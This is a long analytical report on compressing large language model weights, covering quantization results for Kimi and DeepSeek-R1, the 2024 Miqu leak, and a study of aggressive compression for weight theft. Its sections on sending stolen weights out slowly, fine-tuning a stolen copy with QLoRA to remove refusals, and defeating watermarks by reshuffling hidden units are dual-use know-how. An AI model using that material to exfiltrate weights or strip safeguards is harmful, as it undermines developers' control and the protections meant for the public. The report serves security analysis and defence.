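Like Llama 3.1 405B in FP8, K2 Thinking fits on one server with eight H100s, though this leaves little memory for the text the model is processing. A 16-bit version would need four such servers. The smaller size would also help the buyer of a stolen copy. Willison reports that the developer Awni Hannun ran K2 Thinking in its native format on two Mac Studio desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second.

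Efficient serving can also make weights harder to steal. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more chips with fast connections between them. If a group of 64 splits the weights evenly, each chip holds about 24 GB, and an intruder who controlled eight of the chips would find only an eighth of the model in their memory. The protection is limited because the machines have to load the weights from storage, which the intruder may also be able to read.

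If the owner trains a model for four bits, nobody has to quantize the finished model separately, so fewer people and programs need access to the higher-precision weights. The owner could also treat any attempt to quantize the production model as suspicious.

### Less room for further compression

A thief who starts with a 4-bit file can still shrink it, but not by much. Volunteers and companies have made smaller versions of K2 Thinking for computers with less memory. Except in the first two rows, the sizes below come from ubergarm's *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* and Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

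| Version | Size | Reduction from the release | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, calculated | about 2.06 TB | | 19 days |
| Moonshot's INT4 release | 594 GB | | 5.5 days |
| ubergarm, 4.55 bits per weight | 584 GB | 2% | 5.4 days |
| ubergarm, 4.06 bits per weight | 521 GB | 12% | 4.8 days |
| ubergarm, 3.85 bits per weight | 493 GB | 17% | 4.6 days |
| ubergarm, smallest 3-bit version listed | 417 GB | 30% | 3.9 days |
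| Unsloth, 2-bit version | 360 GB | 39% | 3.3 days |

Going from 16 bits to INT4 would save a thief almost 14 days at this speed. Unsloth's 2-bit version would save about two more days, but the model would probably lose some ability. The first reduction does little damage because most of the detail in a 16-bit weight is unnecessary. Moonshot trained K2 Thinking to work with 16 possible values per weight, but not with eight or four.

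The same is true of K3. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* converts it to another 4-bit format, in which each group of 128 weights shares a scale. With 16-bit scales, that format takes up 4.125 bits per weight, only 3 percent less than MXFP4. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts in 2.5 bits per weight, which lets K3 run on one server with eight H200 chips. If the other weights stay in 16 bits, the file would be roughly 960 GB, about 1.6 times smaller than Moonshot's release.

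The smallest useful copy of a model may therefore be about the same size whether the thief starts with 16-bit or four-bit weights. The starting precision still affects how much work the thief has to do and how much larger the file on the server is than the copy that has to be taken out.

### Where 16-bit weights may remain

The master weights exist during training, and a developer may well keep them afterward to train the model further. Moonshot began K3's low-precision training only at the fine-tuning stage, so its training systems may also contain an earlier version that was never rounded.

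A thief who only wanted to use the model would have little reason to look for these files, because they are more than three times as large as the 4-bit ones and the developer has tuned the model to give its best answers with rounded weights. They would be more useful to someone who wanted to train the model further, because training makes corrections too small for a 4-bit weight to represent. But the thief could also expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and train from there. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss after its release to remove its refusals, so it did not regard the 4-bit format as an obstacle.

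The open releases do not show which precision OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses to serve its closed models. OpenAI's model card gives the format of gpt-oss only. But OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it had used for the closed model o3, so it could presumably prepare a closed model for four bits too. A company with many customers would have a strong financial reason to do so.

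## DeepSeek-R1 reduced to under two bits per weight

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. In its native 8-bit format it takes up about 671 GB, slightly too much for a server with eight 80 GB chips. On January 27, Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, described copies that needed only two such chips. Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) reports that the smallest is 131 GB, down from 720 GB.

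The 720 GB figure is rather high for 671 billion 8-bit weights. The 131 GB figure is probably in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger than ordinary ones. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists another of Unsloth's copies at 212 GB and 2.70 bits per weight, which agree only if the gigabytes are binary. The smallest copy would then be about 141 ordinary gigabytes, or 1.68 bits per weight. It would take 31 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second, compared with 6.2 days for the 8-bit original.

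### More bits for the parts that every token uses

Unsloth reached this size by treating the parts of the model differently:

| Part of the model | Share of the weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that the router chooses among | about 88% | mostly 1.56, some 2.06 |
| Attention layers | under 5% | 4 or 6 |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 1.5% | 6 |
| First three layers, which have no separate experts | 0.5% | 4 or 6 |
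| Router | very small | 32 |

(The shares are Unsloth's estimates. The first must be too low, because a file with 12 percent of its weights at 4 bits or more would be larger than this one.)

An error in one expert affects only the tokens that the router sends to it, while an error in the attention layers or the router can affect every token. The parts that affect every token are also small. For example, storing the shared experts at 6 bits per weight instead of 1.6 adds only about 5.5 GB.

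Unsloth also gave more bits to the "down projections" in the first few expert layers. Each expert multiplies the outputs of two weight tables together, which can produce very large numbers. A third table, the down projection, brings them back to a normal size, and any rounding error in it is multiplied by those large numbers.

Other tables can be just as sensitive. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) took a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and rounded a single table in its last layer to 3 bits. The table held 0.7 percent of the model's weights, but the average score on three reasoning tests fell from 65.2 to 48.9.

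Unsloth compared its mixed-precision copies with copies that used nearly the same precision throughout. The scores are out of 10:

| Mixed precision | Score | Uniform precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The 133 GB copy repeated the same few words endlessly. The 149 GB copy wrote programs that showed a black screen or failed to run.

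### One prompt, three attempts

These scores come from a single prompt. Unsloth asked each copy three times to write a Flappy Bird game and scored the programs on ten features, such as random colors and a working score. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* shows that none of the smallest copy's three programs ran as written. Each contained a stray error, such as "score =3D 0", but still earned marks for its other features. Unsloth reports that this copy occasionally produced one wrong token in 8,000. The tables leave out the original model, so they don't show how much quality the copies had lost.

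The hardware results were more solid. On two H100 chips, the smallest copy generated about 14 tokens per second for one user. An Apple computer with 128 GB of memory could hold 59 of the 61 layers on its GPU. The model would also run without a GPU on a machine with 20 GB of memory, but very slowly.

### Independent tests of R1

Two research groups later tested several of these copies properly. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores from nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, while Zhang and colleagues used three tests of mathematical, logical and temporal reasoning and averaged those scores. Sizes are in binary gigabytes except for the original, and the bits per weight in the last two rows come from the conversion above.

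| Version | Size | Bits per weight | Zhao, nine tests | Zhang, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 671 GB | 8 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| llama.cpp, 4-bit | 377 GB | 4.82 | 82.7 | |
| llama.cpp, 3-bit | 298 GB | 3.81 | 81.4 | |
| Zhao's mixed 3-bit | 281 GB | 3.59 | 83.0 | |
| Unsloth "2.51-bit" | 212 GB | 2.70 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| Unsloth "1.73-bit" | 158 GB | 2.02 | | 81.5 |
| Unsloth "1.58-bit" | 131 GB | 1.68 | | 78.7 |

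R1 therefore lost about one point at 2.7 bits and four or five at 1.7. The second figure is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues tested R1 and its copies only once, and the mathematics test had only 30 problems. The original solved 22 of them and the smallest copy solved 20. The tests were also too easy to measure everything R1 could do. A distilled model with 70 billion weights, trained on R1's answers and then quantized to 4 bits, averaged about 81 on them.

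Recall of facts also got worse. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, R1 answered 17 percent exactly right, and the smallest copy answered 14 percent.

How the bits are distributed can matter as much as their number. Zhao and colleagues tested a standard llama.cpp 2-bit format on DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size. The format averages 2.91 bits per weight on this architecture, more than Unsloth's 2.70, but the model's score on the same mathematics test fell from 38.3 to 15.4.

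### Why losses grow below three bits

Each bit removed from a code halves the number of available values, and the remaining values soon become too sparse. Suppose a group of 128 weights follows a bell curve, so that the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. If that weight sets the scale, symmetric integers give these results:

| Bits | Values | Weights that round to zero | Squared error, relative to the squared weights |
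|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | -7 to 7 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 3 | -3 to 3 | 36% | 7% |
| 2 | -1 to 1 | 84% | 59% |

A smaller scale that clips the largest weights reduces the 2-bit error to about 19 percent, still far above the 3-bit error. These errors build up from layer to layer and, in a long answer, from token to token.

Test scores also fall faster as the number of bits shrinks. In *KBVQ-MoE* (2026), a small mixture-of-experts model scored 68.1 at 16 bits, 66.4 with 3-bit GPTQ and 49.1 with 2-bit GPTQ. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* reports that Mixtral, a larger mixture-of-experts model, kept nearly all its accuracy with its experts at 3 bits but not at 2 bits.

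Losses appear sooner on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the distilled 70-billion-weight model scored 65.6 percent on competition mathematics before quantization, 66.7 percent with 4-bit GPTQ and 46.7 percent with 3-bit GPTQ. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found no loss at 4 bits but a drop of over 7 percent on a programming test at 3 bits, with both AWQ and GPTQ.

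### Coding several weights together

GPTQ and AWQ give each weight its own code, while vector quantization gives one code to a group of weights and looks the group up in a codebook, a list of allowed combinations. For example, suppose four pairs of weights are stored at two bits per pair. Coding each weight separately leaves one bit per weight, and the best two values to choose between are 0.5 and -0.5. Vector quantization uses both bits to pick one of four codebook entries for the pair: (0.85, 0), (0, 0.85), (-0.85, 0) and (0, -0.85).

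| Weights | Coded separately | Squared error | Coded together | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.85, 0 | 0.013 |
| -0.1, 0.8 | -0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0, 0.85 | 0.013 |
| -0.8, -0.2 | -0.5, -0.5 | 0.18 | -0.85, 0 | 0.043 |
| 0.2, -0.9 | 0.5, -0.5 | 0.25 | 0, -0.85 | 0.043 |

The codebook cuts the total error from 1.00 to 0.11 and takes no extra bits except those that store the small list itself. The gain is unusually large here because every pair has one large weight and one small one, but grouping weights helps even without such a pattern. When weights follow a bell curve, rounding each one separately to one of four optimally chosen values leaves a squared error of about 12 percent. Coding the weights in longer and longer groups can bring this down toward 6 percent, the theoretical limit at two bits per weight.

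Long groups need enormous codebooks. Eight weights at 2 bits each require 65,536 entries, and sixteen would require more than four billion. Three well-known methods get around this in different ways:

- AQLM adds together entries from several smaller codebooks.
- QuIP# rotates the weights to spread out the outliers, then uses a fixed codebook based on a lattice.
- QTIP uses a trellis, in which the code for each weight overlaps with those of its neighbors, so no large list is necessary.

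In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with simpler ones on Llama-3.1-70B. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice tests. The original model averaged 79.0. The actual sizes are up to 0.25 bits per weight larger than those in the headings.

| Method | Weights coded | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | Separately | 77.0 | 57.4 |
| GSQ | Separately | 78.0 | 75.6 |
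| AQLM with further tuning | Together | | 76.3 |
| QTIP | Together | 78.2 | 77.3 |

The paper's own method, GSQ, starts from GPTQ's result. It assigns probabilities to the values each weight could take, adjusts them to reduce the error of a whole block, and gradually settles on one value for each weight. Better optimization can recover most of what GPTQ loses at 2 bits, even without a codebook.

Multiple-choice scores can hide serious damage from quantization. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the better of two advanced 2-bit methods lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on question answering from 71.0 to 63.7 and its score on the programming test HumanEval from 64.0 to 7.9.

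### Larger models in 2026

Dadgarnia and colleagues also used GSQ on trillion-weight models, for which they considered the codebook methods too demanding. They reduced the experts of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 from about 4.5 bits per weight to 2.13. Quantizing K2.5 took 24 hours on eight H200 chips and used about 17 million tokens of calibration text, 64 times as much as the first GPTQ experiments used. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell from 89.3 to 76.6. For K2.6 the researchers used more varied text, and the score fell only from 87.2 to 83.2. A separate test suggests that the text was part of the reason, since the same change raised a smaller model's GPQA score by six points.

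K2.5 lost a similar share of its score on tasks that took many steps. Across five kinds of agent task, including database work and web shopping, the original averaged 56.2, the GSQ copy 48.4, and an Unsloth copy of about the same size 45.6.

Some models tolerate even fewer bits. The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* reports on a copy of Qwen3.5-397B reduced from about 800 GB to 94 GB, or 1.9 bits per weight. On a 750-question test, the copy made 18 percent more errors than the original. A 137 GB copy was almost indistinguishable from the original. But MiniMax M2.5, another mixture-of-experts model, did badly even at 4 bits.

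In *MiniMax M3 GGUF Quantization*, Marie (2026) reports that quantization shrank MiniMax M3, the successor to M2.5, from 852 GB to about 150 GB while preserving most of its accuracy. Marie hypothesizes that M3's shared expert, which M2.5 lacked, can stay at high precision while the other experts are compressed.

Smaller models fare worse. In *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, Marie (2026) advises against using 2-bit copies of any Qwen3.5 model tested except the largest. *ProQuant* (2026) reports that even with a method designed for very low precision, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 80.9 to 67.3 with experts at 1.5 bits. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found that a 4-bit copy matched the original on agentic coding and a 2-bit copy did somewhat worse. The 1-bit copies scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond.

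Kimi K3 is the most important case for frontier models, but the evidence on it is thin. Unsloth's page *Kimi K3* offers a "1-bit" copy of 594 GB (about 1.7 bits per weight) that picks the same next token as the original 78.9 percent of the time. That number is hard to interpret, because Unsloth found that a copy of a much smaller model had 77 percent agreement on single tokens but scored only 8 percent when the comparison covered 32 tokens in a row. A different token isn't always worse, but Unsloth warned against using such copies of the smaller model as agents.

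Another uploader's *Kimi-K3 UD-IQ1_S GGUF* is 330 GB, or less than one bit per weight. The uploader reports the same HumanEval score as the original and a drop from 85 to 79.5 on MMLU, but does not disclose the method.

### The precision scaling law

Kumar and colleagues tried to predict these losses with a formula. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives the increase in a model's prediction error after post-training quantization as

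δ = *C* × (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) × e^(−*P*/*c*)

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights and *P* the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. Because of the last factor, the damage grows exponentially as *P* falls. If *c* were 0.5, removing one bit per weight would multiply the damage by about 7.4.

The formula also implies that quantization does less damage to a larger model and more damage to a model trained on more text. If *a* were 0.5, four times as much training text would double the damage. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past some point, further training would make the quantized copy worse even though it improved the original.

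Results for large models agree with the claim about size. Qwen3.5-397B withstood 2-bit quantization better than smaller models in its family, and the largest Llama 3.1 lost least in Kogan's 4-bit tests. The claim about training data has no comparable support at frontier size. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a related law, but to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that an earlier law for integers did not fit floating-point formats well. Both papers study models trained at low precision, so neither tests how rounding affects a finished model.

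The formula also has no term for a model's design, which may explain the difference between MiniMax M2.5 and M3. A developer cannot safely assume that long training has made its model hard to compress.

### Removing whole experts

Another way to shrink a mixture-of-experts model is to remove some of its experts. In gpt-oss-120b, the experts take up 60.9 GB of the 65.2 GB file. Removing 32 of the 128 experts in each layer would reduce the file to about 50 GB, and removing 64 would reduce it to about 35 GB. Keeping half the experts at 4 bits takes about as much space as quantizing all of them to 2 bits.

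*REAP the Experts* (2025) describes a method that removes the experts that contribute least to each layer's output, and reports that the pruned models kept high accuracy on a wide range of text and code generation tasks. Merging similar experts instead causes errors that can't be undone, because the router can no longer control each expert separately. A thief interested only in programming might accept a copy without the experts that mostly serve other subjects.

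Removing weights probably loses more knowledge than rounding them does. Zhang and colleagues deleted scattered weights, not whole experts, from the distilled 70-billion-weight model. With 40 percent of its weights deleted, the model's share of exact answers on MuSiQue fell from 13 to 6 percent, while its reasoning average fell only from 80.7 to 76.8.

### What remains at four, three, two and 1.6 bits

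The table below gives the size of a trillion-weight model at each precision and the best evidence on large models near that precision. All these copies run without retraining.

| Bits per weight | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 4.6 days | R1: 0.8 of 83.5 points at 4.8 bits |
| 3 | 375 GB | 3.5 days | R1: 0.5 to 2 points at 3.6 to 3.8 bits, 0.9 at 2.7 |
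| 2 | 250 GB | 2.3 days | K2.6: 4 of 87 points on science; K2.5: 13 of 89 on science and 8 of 56 on agent tasks |
| 1.6 | 200 GB | 1.9 days | R1: 4.4 of 83.1 points at 1.7 bits |

At 4 bits per weight, a near-frontier model usually keeps almost all its ability, and a carefully made copy at about 3 bits keeps nearly as much. At 2 bits, the model still answers most hard questions but can become noticeably less reliable, both on those questions and as an agent. At 1.6 bits, R1 kept most of its ability on short reasoning tasks, but other models have broken down completely, so a thief would have to test such a copy to know how well it worked.

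Published copies can use more bits per weight than their labels suggest, which makes the evidence look better than it is. The "2-bit" version in Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* takes up 350 GB, or 2.8 bits per weight. A "1-bit" copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 that Unsloth ranks above GPT-4.1 on a programming test takes up 192 GB, or at least 2.3 bits per weight. Many results also lack a baseline. For example, ubergarm lists 77.3 percent on the same programming test for a 3.25-bit copy of Kimi K2 Thinking but gives no score for the original.

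The least certain question is how well very small copies work as agents. In November 2026, Unsloth reported that a 1-bit copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made with a new method, passed 69.5 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. That is far better than the earlier warning suggests, though Unsloth did not report the original's score in its text. Tests of hacking skill would be more relevant to theft, but the vulnerability-reproduction study of quantized agents did not test copies below 4 bits.

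## The leak of a quantized Mistral model in January 2024

The compressed copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi were all made from weights that the developers had published. In January 2024, a quantized copy of an unreleased model from the French company Mistral leaked. The model was small compared with today's frontier models, but the case shows what people can do with a quantized copy without ever having had the original.

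### An anonymous upload

Around January 28, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it that day on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and that its test scores soon attracted attention. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some people suspected that an employee or a customer had leaked the model. Others thought Mistral itself had leaked it, because the company had first released its Mixtral model through a torrent, a file-sharing link, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

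By January 31, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had written that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

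Later research confirmed part of this account. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to tell from the weights whether two models are related. Each layer calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Two models trained separately are unlikely to have similar units in the same positions, but a retrained model normally keeps the order of the original. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions match. It showed that Miqu was derived from Llama 2 70B.

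### Three files of 25 to 49 GB

The model page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, which is a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. Backyard AI's *Senku Full 70B* (2024) explains that software can split a GGUF model between a computer's main processor and its GPU, so running the model does not require an expensive GPU with enough memory to hold all of it.

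Miqu has about 69 billion weights, so a 16-bit file would take up 138 GB.

| File | Size | Bits per weight | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, calculated | 138 GB | 16 | 31 hours |
| q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 11 hours |
| q4_k_m | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 9 hours |
| q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 6 hours |

The file names refer to 5-, 4- and 2-bit codes, but the files average more bits per weight because they also store scales and keep some tables at higher precision. Mensch mentioned only one quantized version. The leaker may have made the two smaller files from the largest, or Mistral may have supplied all three.

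The copy was good enough for people to want it. The Decoder reports that in most early tests it equaled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model. But a Slashdot commenter who had tried it called it an average model of its size.

### Converting the copy back to 16 bits

GGUF files are convenient for running a model, but most software for training and merging models was built for ordinary 16-bit files. Within about three days, another user, 152334H, had converted the 5-bit file to 16-bit. The result, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, has the format and size of an original but does not contain the original weights, although Labonne called it "unquantized".

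Rounding discards information that no later conversion can recover. Suppose a group of weights has a scale of 0.1286, as in the first example of rounding to four bits. Weights of 0.12 and 0.14 are both stored as the integer 1, and both become 0.1286 when converted back. A 16-bit file can record that number precisely, but nothing in the quantized file shows which weight was smaller. Similarly, a group with 5-bit codes contains at most 32 different values after conversion.

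The converted model should therefore perform about as well as the 5-bit file and no better. 152334H gave both versions the same creative-writing request and got roughly similar answers, which shared most of the first sentence and then diverged. Small differences in how the two programs do arithmetic could explain this, because one changed word affects every word after it. Nobody outside Mistral can measure how much quality the 5-bit copy lost, because Mistral never published the original.

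Converting the quantized weights to 16-bit makes ordinary training possible again, because 16-bit weights can store the small corrections that low-bit codes would round away. Training also doesn't require the original weights, since it starts from a model that already works and adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers.

### Training small matrices on top of a frozen model

Training a model takes a lot of memory even at 16 bits. *QLoRA*, which also introduced the NF4 format, reports that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA needs more than 780 GB. That is 12 bytes per weight, enough for the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2) and two running averages that a common training algorithm keeps (8).

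QLoRA avoids most of this by never changing the model's own weights. It stores them in 4 bits, freezes them, and adds two narrow tables of trainable weights beside each large table. If *W* is the frozen table, *X* the input and *s* a constant, the output becomes

*XW* + *s* × *XL*₁*L*₂

The two added tables, *L*₁ and *L*₂, together form an adapter. A frozen table of 8,192 by 8,192 contains 67 million weights. If *L*₁ is 8,192 by 32 and *L*₂ is 32 by 8,192, the adapter has 524,288 weights, or 0.8 percent as many. The shared dimension, 32, is called the rank.

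At each step, the software temporarily converts the 4-bit weights to 16 bits, calculates the output, and works out how changes to the adapter would affect the error. It then updates only the adapter, whose weights are in 16 bits. Since the frozen weights don't change, they can stay stored in 4 bits.

This reduces the memory needed for the 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, so one professional GPU is enough. Quantizing the scales too cuts their size from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight, which accounts for about 3 GB of the saving. The researchers fine-tuned their best chatbot, Guanaco 65B, on a single GPU in 24 hours.

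Starting from 4-bit weights made almost no difference to scores in their tests. After fine-tuning four sizes of LLaMA on two sets of instructions, they measured an average MMLU score of 53.1 percent with NF4 and 53.0 percent with 16-bit weights. They concluded that fine-tuning can fully recover the performance lost to quantization, as measured by the tests they used. Fine-tuning does not restore the original weights, and a fine-tuned copy may still be worse at something that neither the training data nor the tests cover.

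### Senku-70B

People soon used the method on Miqu. In *Senku-70B-Full*, ShinojiResearch describes a model made by loading 152334H's conversion in 4 bits and training a rank-32 adapter with one pass through SlimOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. By February 6, nine days after the leak, the model was available for a consumer chat program.

The weights had by then gone from Mistral's original to 5 bits, back to 16, and down to 4 for the training. ShinojiResearch merged the adapter into a 16-bit version afterward. Senku scored 85.09 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and ShinojiResearch credits it as the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 there. On broader tests, the results were mixed:

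| Test | Converted Miqu | Senku-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| ARC (science questions) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| Average | 76.6 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning made Miqu better at mathematics but more likely to repeat common misconceptions. It could change the model's behavior without ruining its abilities, but it did not make the model better overall.

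ShinojiResearch also shared the adapter separately, to save bandwidth for people who already had Miqu. If the model has the same dimensions as Llama 2 70B, the adapter contains about 414 million weights and takes up 0.8 GB at 16 bits per weight. One person can therefore train an adapter and share it with everyone who has the copy.

### Removing safeguards from a stolen copy

With QLoRA, a thief could probably fine-tune a quantized copy of a model to remove its refusals. The QLoRA paper describes fine-tuning as a way to add desirable behavior or remove undesirable behavior, and a thief would count refusals as undesirable. The paper did not test removing refusals, but the procedure would be the same with different training examples.

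Hardware would not be much of an obstacle either. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model with QLoRA would take about 740 GB of memory, or ten 80 GB chips, if memory use grew in proportion to the number of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning would take 12 TB, or 150 chips. Anyone who could run the stolen model on seven chips could probably get three more. Safeguards trained into the weights therefore give little protection after a theft, and filters on the developer's servers give none, because the thief doesn't use those servers.

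The evidence from Miqu itself is anecdotal. The Slashdot commenter complained that the leaked model had its "refusal dial turned up to 11". A month after the leak, another user released a mixture of Miqu and a storytelling model. The hosting company Featherless describes this mixture as "uncensored" on its page for *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024). Neither the commenter nor Featherless measured how often the models refused.

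### Merges and the failure to control copies

Midnight-Miqu was one of many merges, which combine existing weights without any training. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram enlarged Miqu by stacking three overlapping sections, layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80. The 120 layers fit together because every layer's input and output are lists of the same length. The merged model has 103 billion weights, all copied from Miqu, so anyone with Miqu could rebuild it from a few lines of instructions. *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes another merge, which alternates sections of Miqu with sections of a different model. Neither page shows benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether the merges were improvements.

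152334H had added a license that forbade merging the converted weights without permission. Hugging Face nevertheless lists 50 merges, along with 25 fine-tuned versions, 13 adapters and 14 new quantized copies. Some merges may have had permission, but wolfram argued that nobody can restrict the use of machine-made weights because nobody owns them.

Removing the files would probably not have worked either. When a user asked for their removal in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person promised to upload them again and another was already sharing them by torrent. Rather than ask for their removal, Mensch proposed a change to the model page with the note "Might consider attribution", and miqudev accepted it. The files were still there about a year later.

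### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta had lost control of its first LLaMA models in a similar way ten months earlier. According to Fortune (2023), it had made them available only to approved researchers and government organizations. Soon after applications opened, a 4chan user posted a torrent link to the whole package, which *Runaway LLaMA* lists as four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, they take up about 236 GB. The models were quantized only after the leak, when volunteers soon made 4-bit copies that ran on laptops with llama.cpp, which began as a version of Meta's LLaMA code for ordinary computers. At 4 bits, the smallest model needs about 5 GB of memory.

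### Copies that customers already have

An output limit at Mistral would not have prevented the Miqu leak, because Mistral had deliberately given the customer a copy. After that, the security of the weights depended on the customer's systems and staff. An output limit at the customer might have helped, but even at 10 megabits per second, someone could have sent the 5-bit file out overnight, and an employee could have carried it out on a memory card.

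The leak probably would have happened even without quantization. The LLaMA leak involved far more data, and someone with permission to handle a 138 GB file could have leaked it too. The smaller files mainly made the model easier for strangers to download and run.

Some customers still want models on their own machines. In the Mad Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (2026), Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, explained that customers have the company's software once they deploy it. Unless the hardware keeps the weights sealed, they can leak from each of these customers' machines.

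Outsiders can also misuse a model that stays with its developer, but the damage is easier to contain. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and the group used information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. Fortune mentions no copying of weights. If the group only used the model on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could cut off its access, whereas Mistral had no way to disable the copies of Miqu.

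### What the watermark may have revealed

Mensch said that the leaked copy had a watermark and that the leaker worked for a customer. He did not say what kind of watermark it was or whether it led Mistral to that customer, and Mistral does not appear to have explained publicly since. Mistral may have found the leaker through the watermark, but the customer may instead have reported the leak, or the employee may have confessed. Mistral could also have asked each customer, since it had selected only a few.

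A watermark could have identified the customer whose copy leaked if each customer's copy had a different one. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that reorders a model's hidden units and adjusts the neighboring tables of weights to match, so the model still gives the same answers. The developer can give each customer's copy a different order, then identify a leaked copy by comparing it with the original. The mark survived quantization to 3 bits in the paper's tests, but a leaker who knew the method could shuffle the units again. The developer could then still prove that the model was a copy but could not tell whose it was.

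Mistral probably did not use this method on Miqu. Zhu and colleagues note that the test that linked Miqu to Llama 2 fails if someone has shuffled the hidden units. Their result does not rule out a different watermark in the weights or one in the model's answers.

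## An experiment in compressing weights for theft

The compressed copies of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and Miqu all had to work as soon as someone loaded them, but a thief could accept a copy that needs retraining first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how small such a copy can be. Two of the four researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The team concludes that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, but their measurements support a factor of about 14, for one small model.

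The larger number was added recently. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version that Brown and Mazeika presented at a 2024 workshop, claimed at most 16-fold compression. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' questions and can read the unencrypted weights. The thief can't carry a drive out of the building, so they have to send the model out over the network, slowly enough that nobody notices. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

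### A copy that needs retraining

A company serving a model reads its weights for every token, so it needs a format that decodes quickly and is accurate without further repair. A thief only has to decode the file once and can repair some of the damage from compression later, on other machines. Some loss is unavoidable at these sizes. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) estimates that lossless compression could make 16-bit weights only about 1.5 times smaller.

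Brown and colleagues used a form of vector quantization that builds its codebook by clustering similar groups of weights. The method subtracts the quantized weights from the originals and quantizes the remainder in the same way, up to four times, then adds a scale for each group. If a group has eight weights and the codebook has 256 entries, each pass uses 8 bits per group, or one bit per weight. With groups of sixteen, each pass would use half a bit per weight.

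After rebuilding the weights, the researchers trained the model on general web text and then on instructions paired with good answers, both from public datasets. AQLM also uses codebooks, but any later tuning has to produce weights that still fit them. In this experiment, the retrained weights can take any value because the thief no longer needs the compressed file.

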